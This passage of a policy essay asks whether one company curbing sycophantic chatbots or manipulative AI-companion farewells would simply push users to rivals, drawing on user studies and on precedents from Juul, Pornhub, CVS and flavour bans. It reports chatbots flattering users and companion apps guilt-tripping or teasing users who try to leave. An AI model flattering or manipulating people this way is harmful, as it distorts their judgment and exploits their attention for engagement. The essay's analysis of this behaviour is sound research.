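*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people prefer flattery to neutrality. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

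If nothing hindered switching and everyone acted on even a slight preference, more than half of these users would leave a neutral chatbot for a flattering rival. Of the results here, this one most raises the expected share of users who would leave.

But the participants had to choose a chatbot, and all three were equally easy to reach. Most regular users in Enock and Margetts's survey hadn't even changed the tone setting, so few are likely to change providers to get a different tone. The neutral version was also unusually plain, because a second AI step removed any validating language left in its replies. A company could restrain its chatbot considerably without going that far.

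The results of the four teams are easier to reconcile once the alternatives are side by side.

| Experiment | Flattering chatbot | Alternative | What participants favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Treats the user's actions as justified | Condemns them | The flattering one |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validates political views | Challenges them | The flattering one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agrees with the user | Neutral, or challenges the user | The flattering one, chosen by 54.6% |
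| Conlon and Schwardmann | Boosts the user's confidence | Ordinary chatbot, already mildly flattering | The ordinary one, by a very small margin |

All four results make sense if people like validation up to about the level of today's products and get little from more of it. If so, a little restraint would make a product only slightly less appealing to users, but the loss of appeal would grow as the company moved towards strict neutrality.

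Another possible explanation is the kind of task. Few people's self-respect depends on how they divide a savings budget, but someone describing a fight with a partner may badly want to hear that they were right. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment asked for AI help more often when a task had a correct answer and less often when it was a moral one, so their sample of tasks may miss the situations where people most want flattery. Repeating their design with personal conflicts would show which explanation matters more. Until then, their result is safer to apply to practical advice than to emotional support.

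### What happens over several weeks

Testing whether flattery becomes tiresome takes more than one chat. In another study in the same paper, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake.

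Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one, even though neither chatbot had access to earlier conversations. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

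These participants were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating their real-world interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no better or worse. The effect is small, but if weeks of easy agreement make friends seem less satisfying, someone who loses a flattering chatbot may be quicker to look for another one. The diversion ratio would then be higher among long-term users than among new ones, and delaying restraint would make the problem harder to fix. This remains a guess, because the study didn't take the chatbot away.

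The study's one measure of actual leaving is dropout. About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three versions, including the neutral and challenging ones. This lowers the expected share of users who leave, but only slightly, because the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing.

An adviser that forgets every conversation is also a poor stand-in for a companion. The 28-day trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* lasted longer, but it asked participants to use the chatbot every day, so it couldn't show who would have stopped using it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites an earlier study, in which people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, as evidence that AI companions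 can relieve loneliness. If they can, h0 may be higher for lonely users than critics of these apps assume.

### Manipulative goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues studied manipulative replies that companion apps send when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative. A companion might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, or claim that it needed the user.

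The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The tactic did not appear on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing. Companion apps can therefore be built without it, and a user who switches apps could easily encounter more or less of it.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. All five manipulative messages kept people longer. The most effective was a teaser, in which Jessie accepted the goodbye but said it wanted "to say one more thing"; people who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

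The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement matches only the increase in messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

The company's gain per conversation is smaller still. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% on two newer systems. The average conversation would be about 11 seconds longer if an app's users said goodbye as often as Cleverbot's, the app replied manipulatively as often as PolyBuzz, and every such reply worked as well as the teaser. Heavy users would lose more time, because people said goodbye in over half of the longest conversations. The calculation leaves out any effect on whether users come back the next day, which De Freitas and colleagues did not measure.

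In a separate experiment on intention to quit, 1,137 people saw a short exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Intention to quit | Seconds spent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 46 | 16 |
| "Grabs" the user to stop them leaving | 74 | 63 |
| Says it needs the user | 70 | 42 |
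| Demands an answer | 60 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 48 | 43 |
| Teases one more thing | 43 | 98 |

The two columns come from different groups of people, who saw differently worded neutral farewells. Even so, the first three manipulative replies clearly make people want to quit, so a company that drops them should keep more of its users. The other two don't differ significantly from a neutral farewell. The teaser is the most troubling reply because it keeps people longest and they barely resent it.

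But keeping people in a conversation is different from attracting them to an app. Enjoyment didn't explain why participants stayed. Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, while anger led some people to send extra messages, often to tell Jessie off. Of the participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% said again that they wanted to leave. These people seem unlikely to look for a new app because their old one had started letting them leave.

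Any kind of restraint gives users a reason to look elsewhere if it removes something they love, such as a character or a habit of warm praise. Removing a trick they never wanted doesn't, even though the company's measured use will fall. Some of the lost time may go to a rival app, but it can just as easily go to sleep or dinner.

### When less engagement pays off later

OpenAI ran an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, on a flattering version of GPT-4o called HH. Users came back more often to HH, which is evidence that flattery can raise use at least for a while. But companies' A/B tests often last only days or weeks, and a short test will miss any annoyance that builds up slowly.

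*Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Facebook data scientists, describes a test in which the company sent some users far fewer notifications, keeping those they were most likely to care about. At first these users opened the app less, and a short test would have found only that drop. Over a year, the drop turned into a gain.

Google had a similar experience with advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people learn to ignore adverts after seeing too many poor ones. To measure this, they showed two groups different adverts for a long period, then showed both the same adverts and compared how often they clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned. The work helped persuade Google to halve the number of adverts on mobile searches, because the immediate loss of revenue was a poor guide to the long-run effect.

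These tests are a reason to expect a smaller share of users to leave when restraint removes something that annoys them. They also weaken the claim that a company will lose out if it acts alone, since both companies gained without waiting for their competitors.

These findings are less reassuring about flattery. Most people find excessive notifications and bad adverts irritating from the start, while participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial still liked the flattering chatbot after three weeks. A chatbot's needy goodbyes probably irritate people from the start too. To learn the long-term effect of warm praise, a company would need to run a test for many months and follow the people who left as well as those who stayed.

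### The users no experiment covers

Nearly all of these participants were adults recruited online and paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot. Their answers are a reasonable guide to the 95 ordinary users in the worked example, but offer little evidence about the five heavy users, whose departure could reverse the result.

A few findings hint that heavier or lonelier users are not especially easy to sway. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after a chat than people who used it less. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects were stronger among people with weaker social networks. But someone who uses ChatGPT every week for work is very different from someone who talks to an AI partner for hours each night. How easily users are swayed is also a separate question from how likely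 they are to leave.

The evidence on the second point is observational. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often actively sought affirming replies. These users have more reason than most to switch to a more flattering provider, so the averages from paid volunteers probably understate how many of them would leave.

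Some users on the same forum moved in the other direction. Many found the praise irritating, and some reported that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. A restrained company may therefore attract people who are tired of flattery. This would help its revenue but might do less to reduce total harm, because people who notice and dislike flattery are probably not the ones it hurts most.

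None of the experiments included children or teenagers, people in a mental health crisis, or people who lost an AI companion after months of using it. Some of these gaps exist for good ethical reasons. No ethics board would let researchers give a suicidal teenager a chatbot that agrees with everything, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing their participants.

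Adults who already use companion apps would be easier to study. Researchers have paid people to go without a social media app and recorded what they did instead. Doing the same with companion apps would replace some of the guesswork about d with a measurement.

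## When one company withdrew a product alone: Juul, Pornhub and CVS

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from companies in other businesses that withdrew something popular while their rivals kept offering it. Juul pulled fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes from American shops and later stopped selling mint ones. Pornhub deleted about 80% of its videos. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco.

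### Juul's fruit flavours

In 2018, Juul was by far the most popular e-cigarette brand among young Americans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was pressing it to curb the sharp rise in teenage vaping. That November, Juul stopped selling most of its flavours, including mango, in shops but kept selling them on its own website. Mint, menthol and tobacco stayed in shops. Competitors such as NJOY and Vuse could still sell fruit flavours anywhere.

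The American Cancer Society's *JUUL Sales Recover Within Weeks of Self-Ban on Vaping Flavors* describes a study by Alex Liber and other researchers at the charity, who tracked sales in convenience, food and drug stores from January 2015 to October 2019. Juul's sales dipped after the withdrawal but reached a new high within 12 weeks. The mix of flavours changed a great deal.

| Share of e-cigarette sales in shops, all brands | October 2018 | April 2019 |
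|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| Mint and menthol | 33% | 62.5% |
| Tobacco | 16.6% | 22.3% |
| Sweet and other flavours (the remainder) | 17.1% | 6.1% |

At first, most customers seem to have changed flavour and stayed with Juul. Rivals benefited later, as fruit regained 6.8 of the 24.2 percentage points it had lost (28%) in five months, reaching 15.9% of sales by September 2019. The American Cancer Society attributes this increase to NJOY, Vuse and other competing brands.

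This case only partly supports critics of unilateral restraint. In the formula for total harm, someone who switches from Juul's mango to Juul's mint belongs to s, the share of use that stays with the restrained company. But hA′ is barely lower than hA, because a mint pod delivers nicotine just as a mango one does. The withdrawal failed mostly because Juul had changed so little, and it would have failed even if Juul had had no competitors.

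Teenagers also switched to other flavors when Juul withdrew mango. According to Good Morning America's *E-cigarette sales still strong even without flavored products*, the share of high-school students who vaped that used mint or menthol rose from 16% in 2016 to 57% in 2019, although some of that increase may have come before the withdrawal.

Liber concludes that companies' own restrictions are unlikely to improve public health. The sales figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers had no comparison group. The market was growing fast before November 2018, so Juul might have sold even more if it had kept its fruit flavours in shops. Liber also told Good Morning America that Juul probably got a boost from its new part-owner Altria, a tobacco company with a huge distribution network. But the shop data leave out purchases from Juul's website, so they understate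 how much fruit-flavoured vaping continued.

### Juul's mint pods and the rise of Puff Bar

A year later, in November 2019, Juul withdrew mint as well. This time its customers had fewer Juul flavors to switch to, although the company still sold menthol.

Gaber, Gammon and colleagues (2022), in *JUUL's 2019 removal of mint-flavored pods and changes to the retail environment*, compared sales in convenience and food stores before and after this withdrawal, in Florida and across the United States. Juul had held over 66% of the market in both. By January 2020, its share had fallen to 55.1% nationally and 37.1% in Florida. The second-largest brand was Vuse nationally, with 18.1%, and Puff Bar, a newly popular disposable e-cigarette, in Florida, with 15.0%. Menthol grew strongly, as did "concept" flavours, whose names don't refer to a particular taste.

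Total e-cigarette sales rose in Florida but fell nationally. Since Juul's own sales declined, its rivals must have gained more than Juul lost in Florida and less than it lost nationally. Critics would predict the Florida result, where the diversion ratio looks like 100%. The national figures are consistent with some people having stopped vaping or cut down.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that switching between brands and flavours compensated for the loss of mint pods. That fits Florida, where sales rose, better than it fits the national total, which fell. But the national fall isn't clear evidence that the withdrawal worked, because other events may also have reduced sales. An outbreak of severe lung injuries had put vaping in the news, and in December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21. Neither explains the rise in Florida, which had the same news and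 the same federal law. Puff Bar may have reached Florida's shops sooner. If so, the national diversion ratio may have been low only because the substitute hadn't arrived yet.

Puff Bar's nicotine was not obviously more harmful than Juul's, but the company may have been a worse provider in other ways. Investigators and lawyers had gone after Juul because it was the market leader, and a newcomer has less of a reputation to lose. Disposables also did well later because the federal flavour policy of 2020 did not cover them. Truth Initiative's *Monitoring E-Cigarette Trends in the United States* reports that e-cigarette sales grew by 47% between 2019 and 2023. Juul's withdrawal is not to blame for all of this, but it gave a new type of product an opening at a convenient time.

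Juul's two withdrawals also suggest a trade-off between making a withdrawal effective and keeping customers. The mint loophole made the first withdrawal nearly useless, but it kept customers with a company that the FDA was watching closely. When Juul narrowed the loophole, more of them left. A chatbot company that lets users turn the old flattering personality back on in the settings would face the same trade-off.

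### Pornhub's unverified videos

In December 2020, the *New York Times* published allegations that Pornhub hosted videos of people who had not consented to appear in them. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub's owner, MindGeek (now called Aylo), and Pornhub deleted every video from an uploader whose identity it had not verified. The number of videos on the site fell from 13.8 million on 9 December to 2.9 million a week later. MindGeek owned several other large adult sites, but a representative told BuzzFeed News that the changes would apply to all of them, so the company was not leaving users an alternative of its own, as Juul did with mint pods.

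Pornhub's two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, changed nothing. They had 9.7 million and 8.8 million videos before the deletion and almost exactly as many afterwards.

*Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* (Madio, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with daily traffic figures. According to slides Madio and colleagues presented in January 2025, the data covered 48 adult video sites in eight countries and, for comparison, about 300 news, social media and entertainment sites. The estimated effect of the deletion is the change in visits to adult sites relative to these other sites. This comparison accounts for changes in general internet use, but not for other events that affected adult sites in particular.

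MindGeek's sites lost 41% of their traffic within a month, according to the working paper. On the slides, the loss ranges from 37% to 51% across versions of the analysis. Many visitors evidently cared a great deal about the deleted videos, since they left even though nearly three million others remained.

The slides show rivals' traffic rising by no more than about 9% at first, and in one version hardly at all, then growing by a further 1.3% to 1.4% a week. Someone who studied only the first month might have concluded that much of the lost use had disappeared rather than moved to rivals. In Facebook's long test of notifications, described in the previous section, the early figures instead made restraint look worse than it turned out to be. A chatbot company's first-month numbers could easily mislead in either direction.

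### How much of Pornhub's traffic went to worse sites

Over six months, visits to small "fringe" sites rose 55% and visits to the large mainstream rivals rose 10%, according to the working paper. Madio and colleagues describe the fringe sites as mostly reliant on pirated videos and often malicious, which makes them a good example of a worse provider. These sites started small, so their larger percentage gain amounted to fewer added visits. In the January slides, the fringe gained 6 to 7 million visits a day and the mainstream rivals 27 to 43 million, so between an eighth and a fifth of the increase went to the fringe.

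However, the slides and the working paper are hard to reconcile. According to the slides, MindGeek lost 25 to 28 million visits a day. If that was between 37% and 51% of its traffic, it had about 49 to 76 million visits a day before the deletion. To gain even 27 million visits a day from a 10% rise, the mainstream rivals would have needed 270 million to begin with, several times as many as the market leader had. So the working paper's 10% implies a much smaller gain for the mainstream rivals than the slides do, and a larger role for the fringe sites.

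The conclusions also differ. On the slides, Madio and colleagues write that rivals gained at least as much traffic as MindGeek lost. In the working paper, they write that rivals absorbed much of the displaced traffic. The working paper's claim is safer. The figures count visits rather than people, and someone who used to find a video on one site may now look through three, which inflates the rivals' figures. A slow rise over six months is also harder to attribute to one event than a sudden drop. The diversion ratio was probably high, but not necessarily 1.

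Even with a ratio of 1, the deletion could have reduced harm. Suppose that 41% of visits left, all of them for rivals, and that the deletion halved the harm per visit on Pornhub. If every visit had been equally harmful before, the rivals would have to be about 1.7 times as harmful as the old Pornhub to cancel that benefit. XVideos and XNXX were probably about as bad as Pornhub had been, since they went on hosting unverified videos, but the fringe was worse. If the fringe was twice as bad as the old Pornhub and took a fifth of the displaced visits, the rivals would on average be 1.2 times as harmful, well short of 1.7.

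But the people who left were presumably those who most wanted unverified videos. If their visits had caused 80% of the harm, the break-even value would fall to about 1.1, and an average of 1.2 would make the deletion counterproductive. These harm numbers are invented, and no traffic study could measure the real ones, because most of the harm fell on people in the videos rather than on visitors. But they show that the diversion ratio alone can't settle this case.

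Madio and colleagues found that fringe sites received a surge of visitors from search engines and from aggregators, which collect links to videos on other sites. People could find a fringe site they had never heard of by searching for the type of video that Pornhub had removed.

MindGeek responded by filing more copyright complaints to get pirate sites' pages removed from search results. A restrained company can therefore sometimes make its worst rivals harder to reach, and it has a commercial reason to try. A chatbot company would need another way to do this, because a rival's clingy companion chatbot doesn't usually infringe copyright.

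Critics of unilateral restraint tend to leave out that displaced traffic can bring a rival under stricter regulation. In 2024, the European Union designated XNXX a "very large online platform", which brings stricter duties under its Digital Services Act. Madio and colleagues attribute this to the visitors XNXX gained after Pornhub's deletion. But the designation took more than three years, and those duties would not have covered users who had scattered across dozens of small sites.

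### CVS's tobacco sales

CVS stopped selling tobacco on 3 September 2014 in more than 7,800 stores. It gave up about $2 billion a year in sales, according to Fortune (2015). Other retailers could still sell the same cigarettes.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, found that some customers stopped buying cigarettes altogether after CVS stopped selling them. Of the three withdrawals, this one seems the least likely to have had that effect, because smokers could buy a Marlboro at the next petrol station without having to accept a different flavour or search for an unfamiliar website.

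CVS funded the study and took part in its design, analysis and approval, and all six authors worked for CVS at the time. The journal had it peer-reviewed, but CVS had an obvious interest in a favorable result.

Polinski and colleagues used a panel of households that scan everything they buy. They grouped 8,952 households by where they had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling them, then followed the households for a year. A household counted as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months.

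| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Median packs in three months | Stopped buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 4 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 26 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 10 | 19% |

Light smokers are more likely to go six months without buying cigarettes whatever CVS does, so the raw percentages exaggerate the effect. After adjusting for how much households bought and for their income, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes than those that had never bought them at CVS, with a wide margin of error (6% to 81%). Households that had bought both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than those that had never bought at CVS.

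This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases on multihoming, or using more than one provider. People who already bought cigarettes elsewhere lost almost nothing when CVS stopped selling them, and they accounted for most of CVS's cigarette sales. Based on the average purchases in the study, CVS-only households bought only about a quarter of the packs that CVS sold to the panel. If the same is true of chatbots, restraint will have the least effect on people who already have two or three installed.

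Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with three where it had no stores. They estimate that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months than they otherwise would have, a fall of 1%. All American pharmacies together accounted for only about 4.5% of cigarette sales in 2009. If pharmacies had a similar share in these states, CVS's share was at most about 4.5%, so more than a fifth of its former cigarette sales must have disappeared rather than moved to other shops.

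The timing of the change in sales is another reason to be suspicious of this estimate, besides who paid for it. Sales did not drop significantly when CVS removed the cigarettes, and the gap between the states opened gradually over the following months. If the effect came from fewer impulse purchases at the CVS checkout, most of it should have appeared at once, so something else may have been happening in those states.

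### What independent researchers found about CVS

*Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) used a national survey of smokers in metropolitan areas to compare places by CVS's share of pharmacies. CVS did not fund the study. It found no significant effect among 10,759 daily smokers, who averaged 14 cigarettes a day. Among 3,055 people who smoked only on some days, consumption fell by about 0.4 cigarettes per smoking day in the areas where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies. The average for this group across the whole sample was around four.

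As a check, they repeated the analysis with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had kept selling tobacco, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that smokers were cutting down anyway wherever there were many chain pharmacies.

*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2020) found a 2.2% increase in attempts to quit in counties with many CVS stores, compared with counties that had none. It found no significant effect in rural areas, and no change in the balance between daily and occasional smoking. In an earlier version presented in 2018, the effect was largest among smokers aged 65 and over, who probably visit pharmacies more than most people. Attempts to quit often fail, so this is weaker evidence than a fall in smoking would be.

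Taken together, the studies indicate there was probably a small benefit, mainly for light smokers. Daily smokers, who had the most to gain, apparently bought their cigarettes elsewhere.

### Why a shop's exit differs from a producer's

A shop that stops selling cigarettes can reduce smoking even if they are still easy to buy elsewhere, because many cigarette purchases are unplanned. Phillips and colleagues cite surveys in which between 11% and 30% of purchases were unplanned. In another survey, a quarter of smokers said they sometimes bought cigarettes because they had seen them on display. A person who comes in for toothpaste and sees no cigarettes behind the till may not smoke that evening. Occasional smokers are especially likely to be tempted by seeing cigarettes, while daily smokers feel a moderate craving through much of the day whether or not they see a packet.

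The effort needed to buy a product also affects how much people use it. *Policies regulating retail environment to reduce tobacco availability*, a review of research on tobacco shops, cites a Canadian study in which a third of smokers said they would smoke less if they had to travel further to buy cigarettes. People don't always do what they say they would, but the review also cites a recent meta-analysis that links fewer and more distant shops to less smoking.

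When a producer withdraws a product, everyone who wants it is affected, wherever they shop. After Juul stopped making mint pods, customers could not find them at another petrol station and had to choose another flavour or brand. A retailer that stops selling a product removes only one place to buy it, so the change mainly affects people who would have bought on impulse and has less effect on those with a firm habit.

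Petrol stations sell the same cigarettes that CVS used to sell, so hB equals hA and the worst likely result of CVS's exit was no change.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT resembles both Juul and CVS. OpenAI makes the product, as Juul does, but many people use ChatGPT for something other than companionship, much as many CVS customers come for toothpaste rather than cigarettes. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may start talking about their loneliness because the chatbot responds warmly. If it stopped encouraging this, some of those conversations would probably not happen elsewhere. A person who opens a companion app every night to talk to the same character is more like a daily smoker, and removing the encouragement will not do much to stop them.

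### Substitutes, loopholes and effort

The results differed partly because of how close the substitutes were, whether the company left a loophole in its own withdrawal, and how much effort it took to go elsewhere.

| Withdrawal | Closest substitute | Company's own loophole | Effort of going elsewhere | What happened to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juul's fruit flavours, 2018 | Juul's mint pods | Mint and menthol in shops, fruit online | None | Juul's sales reached a new high |
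| Juul's mint pods, 2019 | Menthol pods and other brands | Menthol | Almost none where rivals were in stock | Total sales rose in Florida and fell nationally |
| Pornhub's unverified videos, 2020 | Similar videos on rival sites | None on its sister sites | Some searching | Rivals absorbed much of the lost traffic over six months |
| CVS's tobacco, 2014 | The same cigarettes in other shops | None | A stop at another shop | Occasional smokers smoked slightly less |

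The closeness of a substitute is a poor guide, by itself, to whether customers will switch. CVS's customers could buy the same cigarettes elsewhere, yet the CVS case has the best evidence that some people cut down. Unlike Juul's customers, who had a substitute on the same shelf, CVS's customers had none in front of them at the moment they might have bought.

Effort seems to matter more, but mostly for people with a weak habit. Daily smokers made the extra stop that occasional smokers didn't bother to make. Having to search appears to have delayed many Pornhub visitors without stopping them. This fits the heavy-user example's assumption that the few people who suffer most are also the most likely to leave for a rival.

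Installing a more flattering chatbot takes a minute, which is less effort than finding another shop, so for people who mainly want warm praise, the mint pods and Pornhub are closer precedents than CVS. None of these cases is very close for people attached to a particular companion. A smoker can buy the same cigarettes at another shop, but someone who has been talking to the same character for a year won't find it on a rival app. They can try to rebuild it there, and how many do will depend on how well the copy works.

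## Legal restrictions on nicotine, opioids and gambling

A law can remove a product from every legal seller at once. People who still want it must then buy a legal alternative, buy the product illegally, or give it up. Restrictions on nicotine, opioids and gambling have had very different results, largely because they left different alternatives available.

### The American restriction on flavoured pods

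In February 2020, the FDA began acting against e-cigarettes with prefilled pods in any flavour except tobacco and menthol. Unlike Juul's voluntary withdrawals, this applied to every brand. But it exempted disposable e-cigarettes and refillable tanks, so someone who had vaped mango pods could buy a mango disposable instead.

In *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands*, Kasza, Hammond and colleagues (2023) followed 9,088 Americans aged 12 to 17 in 2019. Of those who had used sweet-flavoured pods and were still vaping in 2021, 84% had moved to products the policy did not cover.

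The restriction also did not clearly make sweet-pod users more likely to quit. In 2021, 51.5% of them were still vaping, compared with 47.6% of those who had used other products. However, the 2019 survey treated mint and menthol as one flavour, so the second group included users of mint pods, which the restriction also covered. If some of them quit because of it, the comparison understates the restriction's effect.

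Vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds fell from 12% to 6% over the same period. Total harm from teenage vaping therefore probably fell, but this evidence suggests the restriction did little to cause that. Kasza and colleagues point out that young people also used Juul less in Canada and England, which had no such rule.

*Health Risks Associated with Adopting New-Generation Disposable Products Among Young Adults* (Ran, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students who vaped at three American colleges over four semesters. Of the 347 students whose devices the researchers could classify at least twice, 26% took up disposables. These students moved to stronger nicotine and scored higher on one of two dependence scales, but they reported vaping fewer times a day. The study had no comparison group, and disposables had started to spread in spring 2019, so some students would probably have tried them anyway.

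### State bans and the return to cigarettes

Several states went further and banned nearly all flavoured e-cigarettes, including disposables, but still let shops sell tobacco-flavoured ones. In Washington, New York and Rhode Island, extra sales of tobacco-flavoured products replaced roughly 30% of the lost sales of other flavours, according to figures in *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US*.

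Shops could also still sell cigarettes, which are more dangerous than any e-cigarette. In *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024) used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare how vaping and smoking changed among people aged 18 to 29 in states with and without a ban. Relative to states without a ban, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points in states with one, and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points.

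Whether that exchange reduced harm depends on how harmful vaping is compared with smoking. Friedman and colleagues cite a survey in which the average expert put vaping's effect on healthy life expectancy at 37% of smoking's. At that rate, a 3.6-point drop in vaping would offset a 1.3-point rise in smoking. Smoking rose by 2.2 points, so total harm went up. The bans would have reduced harm only if vaping were more than 61% as harmful as smoking.

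Four other teams have studied the state bans with survey data. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (David Cheng, Boram Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared six states that had bans with the rest of the country. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024) and *Comprehensive E-cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use* (Saffer, Ozdogan and colleagues) also found that young adults smoked more. But *Associations between tobacco 21 and state flavour restrictions* (Hawkins, Carey and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 2.7 million survey responses, found that smoking fell.

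| Study | Ages | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 18–29 | Daily use down 3.6 points | Daily use up 2.2 points |
| David Cheng and colleagues, 2023 figures | 18–24 | Down 6.0 points, not quite significant | Up 3.2 points |
| David Cheng and colleagues, 2023 figures | 25 and over | Down 1.2 points | No significant change |
| Cotti and colleagues | 18–20 | Down | Up |
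| Saffer and colleagues | Young adults | Down about 2 points | Up |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 18–59 | Down 0.56 points | Down 0.68 points |

Age explains part of the disagreement. Most people between 18 and 59 are over 25, and neither David Cheng's team nor Saffer's found an increase in smoking among people over 25. A rise among the youngest adults could easily disappear in an average over all ages. This explains why Hawkins and colleagues found no increase, but not why they found a decrease. The journal later published a *Correction* (2024) because the study had used the wrong starting date for Washington, DC's ban, an error that affected some of the results.

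The evidence that smoking increased is weaker for high-school students. David Cheng and colleagues found their smoking rate 1.8 percentage points above trend in 2021 but no significant difference in 2023. An earlier study of San Francisco found that the odds of teenage smoking doubled after the city's ban. *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery* reports critics' objection that the students had answered the survey before the city enforced the ban.

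### Did smoking really rise?

"Up" in the table means higher than expected, since smoking fell everywhere. In David Cheng and colleagues' data, the average smoking rate among young adults fell from 6.7% to 3.8% between 2019 and 2023 in states with bans, and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. If the rate in states with bans had also fallen by 5.8 points, it would have dropped to 0.9%. The actual rate was 2.9 points higher, which looks like a large increase caused by the bans.

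But a rate of 0.9% was not very likely. If smoking had instead fallen by the same proportion in both groups, the expected rate would be 3.5%. The bans would then have added only 0.3 percentage points, and the reduction in vaping would easily outweigh the extra smoking. So the estimated effect, and even whether the bans appear to have done more harm than good, depends heavily on the smoking rate assumed without them. David Cheng and colleagues suggest that smoking in these states may have been approaching a lower limit.

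Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre got similar results when they left out the ten states with the highest smoking rates. Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026), in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, estimate that provincial flavour restrictions raised Canadian cigarette sales by 9.6%. They measured percentage changes, so a low starting level matters less, but they had only a handful of provinces to compare.

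American sales figures also point to substitution. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes for each small e-cigarette pod that shops did not sell because of a restriction. A wider review, *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025), found that youth smoking moved in the opposite direction to e-cigarette availability in 15 of 21 studies, but rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

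Some young adults probably smoked because they could no longer buy the e-cigarettes they liked. The bans left them worse off, and this harm may have offset much of the benefit to everyone else.

Maryland may have avoided this by banning less. Its rule exempted menthol e-cigarettes and refillable devices, and Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre found that both vaping and smoking fell there. The exempted products may have kept people from switching to cigarettes, whereas the federal exemption for disposables weakened the federal restriction by leaving a close substitute on sale. However, David Cheng and colleagues found more smoking among Marylanders aged 18 to 24, so the case for copying Maryland is shaky.

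Illegal sales also weaken these restrictions. Kenkel and Phillips (2026), in *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*, report that products with FDA authorisation made up only 14% of e-cigarette sales in American convenience stores in 2024. The other 86% were illegal, though some of their makers were still waiting for a decision or fighting one in court. Customers could buy these products in ordinary shops instead of from smugglers.

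### OxyContin and heroin

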